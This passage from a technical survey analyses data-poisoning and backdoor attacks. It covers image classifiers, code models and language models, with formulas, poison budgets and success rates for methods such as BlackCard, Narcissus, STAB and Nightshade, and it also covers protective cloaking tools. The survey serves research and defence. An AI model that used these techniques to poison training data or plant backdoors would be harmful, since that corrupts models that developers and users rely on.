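
### Changing only the seed

Two victims trained with the same data and recipe but different seeds can respond differently to the same poisons. An attack on a single target succeeds if training pushes the target past a decision boundary. Suppose the poisons push it past the boundary by d on average, and the result is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of s. The attack then succeeds in 50 percent of runs when d is zero, 84 percent when d equals s and 98 percent when d is 2s. The seed therefore matters most when the average push barely gets the target past the boundary.

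*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a language model backdoor's success varied most across seeds when average success was intermediate. It tested three seeds for each number of poisons from 15 to 24. At the low end, average success was 31–39 percent, with a standard deviation of 7–9 points. In the middle of the range, average success rose from 46 to 69 percent and the standard deviation grew to 14–22 points, peaking at 22 poisons. With 23 or 24 poisons, average success was above 90 percent and the standard deviation was at most 6.4 points. The seed also determined which examples carried the trigger, so the spread was not due to training alone.

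Wang and colleagues repeated each test with five seeds. In the surrogate comparison, the standard deviation of attack success ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 points. It was much larger when the victim used a defense that worked in only some runs. For an ordinary backdoor with two target classes and 0.4 percent poison, success after one such defense averaged 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

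The training recipe can make the seed matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) continued training a language model from different checkpoints with three seeds. Roughly the same number of poisoned batches was enough for a high success rate. The results were noisier at a checkpoint where the learning rate was larger.

For targeted attacks, the effect of the seed is hard to separate from the effect of the target. Each trial in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues changed both, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found large differences between targets. A 45 percent success rate could mean that the attack works on every target in about 45 percent of runs, or that it always works on 45 percent of targets and never on the rest. An attacker who trained several surrogates with different seeds on the same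 poisons could identify the easy targets in the second case, but in the first would learn only that success and failure are about equally likely for any target.

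## Poisoning without the victim's clean training data

In most tests of whether poisoning transfers to a different architecture, training recipe or random seed, the attacker still has the victim's clean training data. An attacker who posts images online or contributes to a shared dataset will often have much less of it.

| What the attacker has | Example | What the attacker may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
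| All the clean data | A public dataset that the victim downloads | Which examples the victim adds or removes |
| Part of it | A user's own photos in a face recognition dataset | The other classes and the size of the dataset |
| Other data from the same distribution | A second sample from the same source | Which examples lie close to the target or the poisons |
| Data from a related domain | Web photos of the same kinds of object | What the victim's examples look like |

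Papers use "black-box" for more than one of these levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) has the entire clean training set, while the one in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) has only a separate sample from the same distribution.

### What the clean data does for the attacker

The attacker needs clean data to train a surrogate. The victim's clean data also directly affects how well the poisons work, because the victim's model learns from both together. The clean examples can strengthen a poison's effect or counteract it.

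Competition is worst for clean-label backdoors. With the usual loss for classifiers, −log p, an example pushes up the score of its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to a photo of a bird and keeps the label "bird". A model trained on clean photos of birds may already give that label a 99 percent probability, so the push is only 0.01 and the model learns little about the trigger. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to a photo of a frog labeled "bird", and the model gives that label a 1 percent probability, the push is 0.99.

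Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, tested attackers who had only some of the victim's data. With 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, backdoors worked best when the images came from all classes, less well when they came from a single non-target class, and worst when they came from the target class. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on frog images containing the trigger learns to rely partly on the frog, which is missing when the trigger later appears on a truck.

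Related data can be more useful to an attacker than some of the victim's own data. In the same study, an attacker who poisoned varied ImageNet photos, with none from CIFAR-10, did better than one who had only a single non-target class of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers should use varied images.

### Surrogates trained on different images

Besides the Convex Polytope experiments with shared training images, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports a test in which the surrogates had only 24,000 images and some victims' extractors trained on none of them. The poisons still transferred, even to architectures the attacker had not used. They worked better on large networks than on small ones, perhaps because large networks fit their training data more closely. However, all the images came from CIFAR-10, so the test does not show whether the poisons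 transfer when the victim trains on a different kind of data.

A data owner who poisons images before releasing them may have only part of the eventual dataset. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) notes that a surrogate trained on a small subset usually performs poorly, which could weaken the poisons, but describes its results as encouraging for owners who start with little data.

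### BlackCard

*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020) introduced BlackCard, a targeted clean-label attack meant to work without knowing the victim model's architecture, weights or training images. For example, the attacker might want the model to classify a plain black card as a dog.

1. The attacker takes a public model for the same task and trains it further with the card labeled "dog".
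2. The attacker takes a photo b of a dog and alters it to make a poison x that minimizes

‖x − b‖² + α(‖f(x) − 1‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(b)‖² + ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖²)

Here t is the card, f(x) is the probability of "dog" in the retrained model, φ gives an image's features in the original public model, and α balances the terms. The first term keeps the poison looking like the dog photo. The other terms make the retrained model classify the poison as a dog, and they move the poison's features away from the dog photo's and toward the card's. This resembles feature collision, but the poison also loses the features that would otherwise explain its label.

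The attacker still has to know the task and the names of the labels. Guo and Liu also recommend a surrogate that is no more accurate than the victim. On handwritten digits, a victim with 83 percent accuracy gave the attacker's label 100 percent confidence when the surrogate was equally accurate, but only 8 percent when the surrogate was 98 percent accurate. They argue that a weaker victim can't detect the features in poison made with a stronger surrogate.

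A single poison succeeded at least 98 percent of the time on five of six datasets, but 10.4 percent on CIFAR-10. With several poisons, the attack always succeeded on all six.

These results are weaker evidence about poisoning without the victim's data than they seem. The public models that Guo and Liu list as surrogates were made for the same benchmarks that the victims used, so the attacker probably had a model trained on the victim's data, though not the data itself. A black card is also an easy target because the clean data has nothing like it to counteract the poisons.

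### Narcissus

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents a clean-label backdoor for an attacker who supplies data for one class, such as photos of their own face. The attacker knows the general task but not the other classes or the victim's architecture.

The attacker trains a surrogate on public data from the same field, then fine-tunes it briefly on images of the target class. Next, the attacker looks for one faint pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about all of these images:

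choose δ to minimize the sum of L(f̂(x + δ), t) over the target-class images x

where f̂ is the surrogate and t is now the target class. The attacker adds δ to a few of the images and leaves their labels alone. To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds a stronger version of δ to any input.

An arbitrary trigger competes with the features of the target class. Narcissus is a method for finding a trigger that acts like one of those features, so the clean images of the class should strengthen the trigger's effect. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such a trigger depends mainly on the target class and little on its boundaries with other classes, which the attacker can't see.

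| Victim's data | Public data for the surrogate | Poisons | Narcissus | Best other clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig (faces) | CelebA | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% | 4.0% |

The public data shared no classes with the victim's data, while three of the five competing attacks used data from every class. The attack that used the public data still outperformed those three because it had a better trigger.

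Narcissus still needs examples of the target class, which in these experiments came from the victim's own dataset. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on these images, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.4 to 85.9 percent. But the attacker used the same images to compute the trigger, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work without them.

The advice on choosing a surrogate is the opposite of BlackCard's. GoogLeNet, the most accurate of three architectures, was the best surrogate against every victim. This may be because any good model learns the general features of a class, whereas BlackCard depends on the victim detecting features of one unusual image.

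An attacker who supplies only one class can also succeed without collecting related data or training a surrogate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, used a public pretrained model to find the images least similar to the rest of the class, then added an ordinary trigger to them. Unusual images are harder to classify, so a model is more likely to learn the trigger. With 5 percent of the target class poisoned in CIFAR-10, a small patch trigger succeeded 31 percent of the time when the images to poison were chosen at random and 86–90 percent of the time when the unusual ones were chosen. This took 250 poisoned images, ten times as many as Narcissus used.

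### Triggers for code models

In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that suggest function names or summarize code. An attacker can use a fixed piece of useless code as a trigger without a surrogate model, but a recent filter called KillBadCode stopped such attacks completely. An earlier attack, AFRAIDOOR, is harder to detect because it renames variables differently in each program. The attacker uses a surrogate model to choose the names, and they work less well when the victim trains on a different dataset.

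Chang and colleagues' attack, STAB, also renames variables but trains the surrogate differently. Ordinary training may end in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply. A trigger found there may depend on details of the surrogate's dataset. STAB looks for a flat region by using sharpness-aware minimization:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

At each step, the attacker moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favors regions with low curvature, where the same shift raises the loss less. For example, if the loss near a minimum is ½hθ², a shift of 0.1 from the minimum raises it by 0.005 when the curvature h is 1, but by 0.5 when h is 100. The attacker then chooses all the new names in a program together, so that each variable keeps one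 name throughout and no two variables share a name.

The experiments used three collections of Python code, two victim models and both tasks, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. The table shows average success rates.

| Attack | Surrogate and victim use the same collection | They use different collections |
|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 85.2% | 77.5% |
| STAB | 85.9% | 85.0% |

STAB lost almost no effectiveness when the dataset changed. Its average advantage across datasets was about 7.5 percentage points, less than the 12.4 percent reported in the paper's abstract. The advantage was close to 12 points only for victim models trained on Py150, the smallest dataset.

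It is less clear how much of this comes from the flat region. Without sharpness-aware training, success on one of the victim models fell by 1.6–5.5 points, depending on the task and the victim's dataset. But these averages include cases where the surrogate and victim used the same dataset, so they don't isolate the effect of changing datasets.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's code or architecture, but does need to know the task and programming language, have similar public code, and get the poisons to make up the right share of the victim's data. All three collections contain Python, and two come from GitHub, so the change of dataset was fairly mild.

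### Turning a number of poisons into a share

*Diversity Matters* and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* both set the poison budget as a fraction of a dataset whose size the attacker knows. Without the size, the attacker can choose how many poisons to release but not what share they will make up. If the attacker releases k poisons, the victim collects a fraction c of them and the victim has N clean examples, the poisoned share is

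ck/(N + ck)

Suppose the attacker releases 500 poisons, expecting the victim to collect them all and have 49,500 clean images. Poisons would then make up 1 percent of the training set. If the victim collects only half the poisons and has 495,000 clean images, the share is about 0.05 percent. Chang and colleagues allow for victims who collect only some of the poisons, but their experiments fix the share of poisons in the training set. A 5 percent share meant about 2,500 poisons for their smallest collection and 10,000 for their largest.

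The attacker could release extra poisons to be safe, but too many can reveal the attack. Zeng and colleagues found that three simpler clean-label backdoors had to poison about 70 percent of the target class to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Accuracy on that class then fell from 94 to around 85 percent, while every other class stayed above 89 percent.

An attacker who supplies the data for one class knows what share of that class is poisoned, but not what share of the whole dataset. Poisoning 10 percent of a class poisons 1 percent of the dataset if there are ten classes of equal size, and 0.1 percent if there are a hundred. For a clean-label trigger, the share of the class may matter more, because the clean images in that class give the model other features to learn instead of the trigger.

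Dilution matters less for attacks that depend mainly on the number of poisons, as some backdoors in language models seem to. Dilution is also easier to predict for public datasets. *SAGE* cites a finding that an attacker who bought expired domains could have controlled roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent, of LAION-400M, a public index of web images.

### Whether keeping data private protects the victim

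An outsider cannot add poisons if the victim trains only on private data and controls every source. This protection comes from controlling the sources, not from keeping the data secret. Secrecy matters when the victim combines private data with public data or outside contributions, as in one of the scenarios that Li and colleagues describe.

Keeping the training data secret seems to offer little protection for ordinary photographs and code, because the attacker can find similar data. Keeping malware samples private gave more protection in the FAIL experiments, where an attacker with only similar apps succeeded about half as often as one with full knowledge. Some attacks hardly use the victim's clean data. Gradient matching needs only the images it alters and a pretrained network, and adding a patch to an image and mislabeling it requires no surrogate model.

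Li and colleagues' test on aerial photographs is closer to the case of data that is hard to imitate. The dataset had 21 classes, such as harbors and parking lots, and the attacker could poison 5 percent of the 1,050 training images. When the attacker had images from every class, adding a patch and changing the label succeeded 92 percent of the time without using any model.

An attacker with only one non-target class succeeded 69 percent of the time. Li and colleagues added faint noise that hides what an image shows, so that the victim would rely more on the patch. The attacker computes this noise with CLIP, using the names of the victim's classes. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web images, and its noise did not help on this unfamiliar data, where the attack succeeded 66 percent of the time. Doubling the permitted pixel change raised success to 79 percent, and switching to a public version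 of CLIP fine-tuned on satellite images raised it to 84 percent.

Private company logs and records of rare events, such as unusual equipment failures, may have no public substitute. Without one, an attacker would struggle to train a useful surrogate or judge which poisons look normal. Secrecy therefore plausibly helps the defender, but none of the attacks above was tested on such data. Rarity could instead help an attacker who does get poisons in, because there are fewer clean examples to outweigh them, as in the threshold example.

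A company that publishes a model trained on its private data may give attackers a partial substitute for that data. BlackCard's attacker similarly worked from public models instead of the training images.

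## Targeted poisoning when the exact target input is unknown

An attacker can often find a substitute for the victim's clean data, but the target input can be harder to replace because it may not exist yet when the attacker releases the poisons. Most tests of targeted attacks avoid this problem by using the same image file to craft the poisons and to test the victim. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a stop sign would have to allow for changes in distance, angle, background, light and camera. Even a small change can matter; for example, feature collision's success rate fell to 7 percent when the target image was mirrored.

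To allow for such changes, the attacker can replace the single target x with T, the range of inputs that might arrive:

choose P to minimize the average of G(θ(P); x, y) over x from T

In the threshold example with 9 clean points, suppose the target could be anywhere from 5.2 to 5.8. One poison at 10 moves the threshold to 5.5, so the attack works only if the target is in the lower half of that range. Two poisons move the threshold to about 5.91, so the attack works across the whole range, but any other B input below 5.91 is also misclassified.

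Some inputs are also much harder to attack than others, even when the attacker has the exact file. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching on 100 airplane photos, targeting each of nine wrong labels. The attack succeeded 79 percent of the time on average. It always worked for 59 percent of the 900 photo-label combinations, but for 17 percent it worked less than 40 percent of the time. An attacker who knows only that the target will be an airplane can't tell which case to expect. Images that a model classified inconsistently during clean training were easier to poison. An awkward camera angle could therefore help the attacker if it makes the model's classification less certain.

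### Using several photos of the target

Aghakhani and colleagues adapted Bullseye Polytope to a target that the attacker has photographed from several angles. The attacker centers the poisons on the average of the photos' features rather than on one photo's features.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this setting on a dataset of cars photographed every 3 to 4 degrees as they rotated. The attacker wanted CIFAR-10 classifiers to label a car as a frog. The researchers used only the 14 cars that clean models recognized more than 90 percent of the time, which made the attack harder.

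With five evenly spaced photos, the attack succeeded on 49.6 percent of unseen views when the victim trained only the last layer. This was over 16 percentage points better than with one photo, and the attacker still needed only five poisons. The improvement was 12 points when the victim retrained every layer.

Averaging works best if the model represents the views similarly. In the earlier two-feature sketch, the Bullseye poisons formed a triangle with corners at (−3, −2), (3, −2) and (0, 4). Views at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) average to (0, 0), and both are inside the triangle. Views at (−4, 0) and (4, 0) have the same average, but both are outside.

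An attacker probably can't use edited copies of one photo in place of real photos of the target. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* that their attack was less successful when they augmented the target photos. They suggest that the poisons were then partly optimized for changes that don't happen to a physical object.

### Matching the size of gradients

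Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a version of gradient matching for varying targets, tested on victims that train from scratch. Let g be the average gradient on the attacker's photos of the target with the wrong label, and let h be the gradient on the poisons. *Witches' Brew* considers only the angle between them. The new attack also considers the distance, by minimizing

‖h − g‖² × (1 − cos(h, g))

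The distance between g and h matters because the poison gradient h is usually much shorter than the target gradient g. The model already fits the correctly labeled poisons quite well, so they produce small gradients, while the mislabeled target produces a large one. Reducing the distance makes h longer.

Suppose g is (10, 0) and an unseen view of the object has the gradient (6, 8). Poisons with the gradient (1, 0) align perfectly with g, and so do poisons with the gradient (5, 0). But one small training step with learning rate η lowers the loss on the unseen view by about 6η with the (1, 0) poisons and about 30η with the (5, 0) poisons.

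Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single step, provided the unseen view's gradient is close enough to g. But a longer h also lowers the loss more on the photos the attacker already has. The proof therefore explains why the attack is stronger in general, but not why it should help with unseen views in particular.

In the experiments, the attacker altered 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 16. The target was either one car seen from different angles or a bird species, whose members vary more. The attacker knew the victim's architecture, and the table gives averages over four architectures. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

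| What the poisons match | Success on cars | Accuracy lost | Success on birds | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average features | 34% | 0.3 | 24% | 0.5 |
| Gradient direction | 64% | 0.1 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Gradient distance | 77% | 0.4 | 59% | 0.7 |
| Direction and distance | 83% | 0.2 | 62% | 0.5 |

On cars, the combined method beat direction alone by an average of 19.5 percentage points. Most of this gain came from a small convolutional network, where success rose from 30 to 76 percent. On a ResNet-18, it rose only from 82 to 90 percent. Each architecture's result is an average of ten runs. The researchers shrank all the photos to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the detail that would differ between real photos.

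Geiping and colleagues found that matching the gradients' lengths made their attack worse. Chen and colleagues found the same when the attacker had the exact target. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, matching gradients by distance alone succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for direction alone. Combining the two raised success to 38 percent.

An attacker who prepares for different views of the target can still be wrong about how the victim trains the model. Poisons made for the cars using a ResNet-18 succeeded 90 percent of the time on that architecture, but 41 percent on MobileNet-V2, 17 percent on VGG11 and 10 percent on LeViT, which has transformer-like attention layers. Poisons made using VGG11 transferred much better, succeeding 61–80 percent of the time on the other three architectures. When the attacker prepared for crops and flips that the victim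 didn't use, success on the ResNet-18 fell from 90 to 34 percent. Reducing the training images to four brightness levels per color channel nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The later version of the study, retitled *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, added ImageNet tests and everyday objects such as a cup and a keyboard. The ImageNet tests used only five cars, chosen because every view of them counted as a "sports car". Other vehicles could fall into different ImageNet classes depending on the angle, so an attacker may not know which label the model would normally give.

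### Targeting a group of similar inputs

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues also argue that an attacker cannot always realistically know the exact target. Their attacker tries to make the model misclassify a whole group, including members the attacker has never seen. The attacker does not have the victim's data or weights, but does have separate data from the same distribution.

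1. The attacker picks a group, either by annotations such as age and race or by clustering. For clustering, the attacker trains a surrogate and uses its internal features to sort the data into 100 clusters.
2. The attacker takes examples of the group from their own data and gives them all the same wrong label.
3. The attacker adds these poisons to the victim's training set, in proportion to the number of clean examples of the group.

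In one CIFAR-10 test, the victim fine-tuned every layer of a VGG-16, and the attacker added one poison for each clean member of the targeted cluster. Accuracy on the five worst-affected of 100 clusters fell by an average of 62 points. Because this average covers only the worst cases, it is more relevant to an attacker who can choose any vulnerable cluster than to one with a fixed target, such as a particular stop sign.

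This attacker doesn't need to know the exact target input, but does need a surrogate model that groups inputs much as the victim's model does. When the clusters came from a ResNet-50 instead, the average damage to the five worst-affected clusters was only 16 points. Quadrupling the number of poisons, from half to twice the number of clean group members, made almost no difference.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for what makes a group vulnerable, using linear support vector machines. They measured how many poisons it took to make the model misclassify at least half of the group. The best general predictor was

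L(θ′; D) − L(θ; D)

where θ is the clean model, θ′ is a model that misclassifies the group, and D is the clean data. If the difference is small, the clean data provide little resistance to the change. An attacker with similar data could estimate this before choosing a group, but descriptions such as age or occupation were not reliable predictors in general.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks on groups defined by annotations, such as comments that mention a particular religion. Even when the attacker had flipped most of a group's labels, accuracy fell on average by only 4 points for the smallest groups of comments and 9 points for the smallest groups of face photos. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. For one group of 314 comments, accuracy fell by 2 points on the smallest language model but by 82 on a larger one. This may be because a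 large model can learn a separate rule for the group, while a small one has to apply the same rule to similar inputs outside it.

Targeting a group can also help a clean-label attacker. Jagielski and colleagues used *Witches' Brew* against 30 CIFAR-10 targets at once. The attack succeeded on 13 percent of the targets when they came from one cluster, but on 7 percent when they were random members of one class.

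### What a wider target costs

With a wider target, the attacker can be less certain of the exact input, but the attack is easier to notice. In tests by Chen and colleagues, switching the target from one car to a whole bird species increased the accuracy loss from 0.2 to 0.5 points, even though the attack succeeded less often.

If a group makes up a share s of ordinary inputs, and accuracy falls by d within the group and by c outside it, overall accuracy falls by

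s·d + (1 − s)·c

In the VGG-16 test, d was 62 points and c was about 1.3. For a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs, the total drop is 0.62 + 1.29, or about 1.9 points. Most of it comes from inputs the attacker didn't mean to affect, because there are so many more of them.

The last few members of a group can require many more poisons than the rest. In early tests, Rose and colleagues required an attack to misclassify the whole group, and a few outliers often determined how many poisons it needed. They therefore counted later attacks as successful once half the group was misclassified. An attacker who wants to cover every possible view of an object may face the same problem with a few unusual views.

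Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might also reveal damage to a group, if the defender knows which groups to check. Such a set is much less likely to include the one image that a conventional targeted attack affects.

### Using a trigger instead

A backdoor attacker doesn't have to predict the input, but someone has to add the trigger to it. A backdoor therefore suits an attacker who wants to fool a face recognition system in person, but not one who wants the system to misidentify a stranger.

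The trigger can also look different from the version in the training data. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks with a fixed trigger became far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changed. An attacker who puts a digital patch in the same corner of every training image may therefore struggle to reproduce it with a sticker in front of a camera.

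Physical objects can still work as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers, using 3,205 face photos of ten volunteers. The attacks were effective, and the attacker didn't always need photos of people wearing the object, because digitally adding it to the training images could create a backdoor that responded to the real object.

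However, a reusable trigger gives defenders something to look for. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a way to search a compromised network for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a brute-force search.

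### Unpredictable wording

In text, an attacker who writes the input can use a phrase as the trigger. If other people write the input, the attacker has to predict their words. While two photos of the same car usually have much in common, two questions with the same meaning may share hardly any words.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to misjudge reviews of one film. Poisons tied to an exact sentence would work only on reviews that contain it. Poisons tied to the film's title would affect more of the film's reviews, but also reviews of other films if those reviews mention the title. Poisons tied to the topic would also affect reviews that never name the film, provided the model recognizes what they are about.

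Jagielski and colleagues grouped similar film reviews into clusters and attacked the clusters with poisons made by flipping review labels. When the attacker added two poisons for each clean review in a cluster and the victim fine-tuned all of BERT, a small language model, accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters fell by an average of 30 percentage points. It fell by 6 points when the victim trained only the last part of the model. The researchers didn't optimize the text of the poisons because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

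Groups may be easier to attack when the data states their shared traits explicitly. Gupta and colleagues compared groups that made up about 3 percent of their training data. The largest accuracy loss was about 80 points for census records that listed the group's traits, 35 for comments containing particular words and 25 for face photos, where the model had to infer traits such as age. The datasets and models also differed, so this is only weak evidence that explicit traits caused the larger losses. Attackers who target larger language models can also tie poisons to a topic instead of an exact phrase.

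## Whether protective poisons work on models trained later

In protective poisoning, people alter their own photos or artworks before posting them, so that a model trained on the images without permission fails to recognize their face or copy their style. Technically, this makes the person who posts the images the attacker and whoever trains on them the victim. The poison has to work for as long as the images are worth collecting, possibly on models that nobody has designed yet.

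### The trainer moves second

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) describe protective poisoning as a game with several rounds, in each of which people post altered photos and the trainer collects them. People can switch to a better tool in the next round, but they can't change the photos the trainer already has. The trainer can wait, then pick whichever model, filter or cleaning method works best on those photos.

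If x is the image and δ the alteration, the person's problem is:

choose δ to maximize the smallest E(T, x + δ) over all T

Here T is any training procedure the trainer might use, now or later, and E is the resulting model's error on new photos of the person. A protective poison has to work in every training run, while an ordinary poisoner may need to corrupt only one.

If each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone releases a model unaffected by a given poison, and the years are independent, the protection has a 33 percent chance of lasting five years (0.8⁵) and an 11 percent chance of lasting ten. Photos can stay useful for facial recognition that long. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30.

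The trainer also has better information. The poisoning tools are public, so the trainer can run them on other images and study the results, while the person can't test the trainer's model. The person has the advantage only if they change how they look in front of the camera, because then the trainer has to choose a model first.

### Face cloaks

Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) are free tools that make faint changes, called cloaks, to a person's photos. Both use known face recognition models as surrogates and change each photo until the features these models extract from it are far from those of the original. A face recognition system that scrapes the photos stores these misleading features under the person's name. It may then match a later, uncloaked photo of the person to someone else.

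For example, suppose one feature has the value 0 for a person's real photos and 4 for a stranger's, and the cloak moves the person's posted photos to 10. A new photo of the person, at 0, is then closest to the stranger's, so it is matched to the stranger. If the cloak affects another model less and moves the posted photos only to 1, the new photo is matched to the right person. One uncloaked posted photo, at 0, also gives the right match.

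### Unlearnable examples and patterned noise

Unlearnable examples are images with added noise that makes a model trained on them perform badly on clean images. The usual method uses a surrogate model to find noise that makes the training images too easy to classify. According to the shortcut account, the victim model learns to predict the label from the noise instead of the object, so it has learned little that helps it classify images without the noise.

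Protective noise can work without a good surrogate because it only has to be easier to learn than the objects in the images. Suppose someone adds a random pattern of +8s and −8s to the pixel values of every CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern for each class. To detect a pattern, a model can multiply each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by the pattern's sign at that position and add up the results. The pattern contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 to the total. If pixel values typically lie about 60 from their average, the picture itself typically shifts the total by only about 60 × √3,072 ≈ 3,300. The pattern's contribution is about seven times larger, so even a linear model can find it.

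This calculation does not depend on the victim's architecture. That is consistent with the earlier results, in which formula-based noise and noise computed on a linear surrogate both worked on deep networks.

Lu, Yang and colleagues found that protective noise did much less damage when the trainer used a frozen pretrained feature extractor. A trainer who starts from a good public model may therefore avoid most of the damage without knowing about the noise.

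*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested a different kind of noise on faces. The attacker altered only the photos of the people being protected, so that a pretrained face model misclassified them. A model trained on these photos recognized the protected people 8 percent of the time, half as often as a model trained on unlearnable examples.

### Style cloaks

People can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning a public image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's works. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that alters artworks to prevent this.

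1. The tool picks a target style that differs from the artist's own.
2. An image model redraws the artwork x in the target style, which gives Ω(x).
3. The tool looks for a faint alteration δ that minimizes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x))‖² + α · max(v(δ) − p, 0)

Φ gives an image's internal features in a public image generator, v(δ) estimates how visible the alteration δ is, p is the visibility limit, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The original and the redrawn version show the same scene, so their features differ mainly in style. The tool can therefore use the permitted change on style rather than objects. A generator fine-tuned on the altered works should learn a blend of the two styles.

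In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists rated Glaze's protection as successful 93–94 percent of the time, compared with 4–5 percent for unprotected art. The rate stayed above 90 percent when the feature extractor used to make the cloaks differed from the one in the mimic's model. It was about 92 percent on a commercial service whose model the researchers didn't know, and 87 percent when the artist had protected only a quarter of their works. These ratings also count a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze.

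### Concept poisons

Nightshade, by contrast, damages the image generator for all its users. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make a generator draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The attacker generates typical cat pictures with a public model, then alters real photos of dogs until their internal features resemble those of the cat pictures. The altered photos still look like dogs and have captions about dogs, so they can pass a check that compares images with captions. Because the generated cat pictures are similar to one another, the poisons also have a consistent effect on the generator's weights. If the attacker used varied real cat photos instead, the effects would partly cancel out.

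Image generators train on hundreds of millions of images, but relatively few show any one thing. In a public set of 600 million images, more than 92 percent of concepts appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images each. Shan and colleagues attacked one model that they trained from scratch on a million images and three public models that they updated with 100,000 new images. With 50 poisons, 70–80 percent of the images generated for the poisoned concept were wrong, and with 200, more than 84 percent were. Attacks that only mislabeled images needed 500 to 1,000 poisons.

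In these first tests, the attacker had the victim's feature extractor or the public model that the victim then updated. Shan and colleagues report strong transfer to other models too. However, the attack needed few poisons because there was little new clean data. For the model trained from scratch, it needed poisons equal to about 2 percent of the clean images related to the concept. The public models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images. If the same percentage applied at that scale, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 images.

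### Waiting for a better model and training against a known tool

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, all the photos the trainer collected of one celebrity were cloaked at the strongest setting. The trainer then tried to identify that person in uncloaked photos by finding the collected photo with the most similar features. WebFace, a standard model, misidentified protected people 55–77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people.

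A trainer who knew about the tools could overcome this protection. The researchers ran the tools on photos of 265 people and fine-tuned WebFace to recognize those people with or without cloaks. The new model misidentified other protected people no more often than it misidentified the average person. The trainer needed only the tools' output, not their code. The fine-tuned model also resisted the cloaks on a second dataset not used in its training.

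A trainer who merely waits doesn't need to know that the tools exist. This trainer applies a newer model to photos collected earlier.

| Tool | Models it fooled | Models it did not fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, its surrogate | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, its surrogate, and several older models | MagFace (March 2021) and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces |
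| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard face models, including MagFace | The fine-tuned CLIP |

The release dates weaken these results as evidence that waiting for newer models defeats cloaks. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results show that cloaks can fail on models their makers didn't plan for, but not that cloaks gradually stop working.

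Using CLIP also took some skill, because ordinary fine-tuning on faces removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers restored the resistance by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The resulting model misidentified people protected by LowKey 16 percent of the time, about twice its normal error rate.

Another test gives better evidence about the effect of time, although it used altered test images rather than poisons. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ImageNet photos to fool four models available in 2015. A ResNet-101 from December 2015 classified 8 percent of the altered photos correctly, while a vision transformer from October 2020 classified 57 percent correctly. The improvement was uneven, since one 2018 model scored 49 percent and one 2019 model scored 26 percent. The transformer classified 83 percent of unaltered photos correctly, so the alterations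 still reduced accuracy considerably after five years.

### Simple ways around style protection

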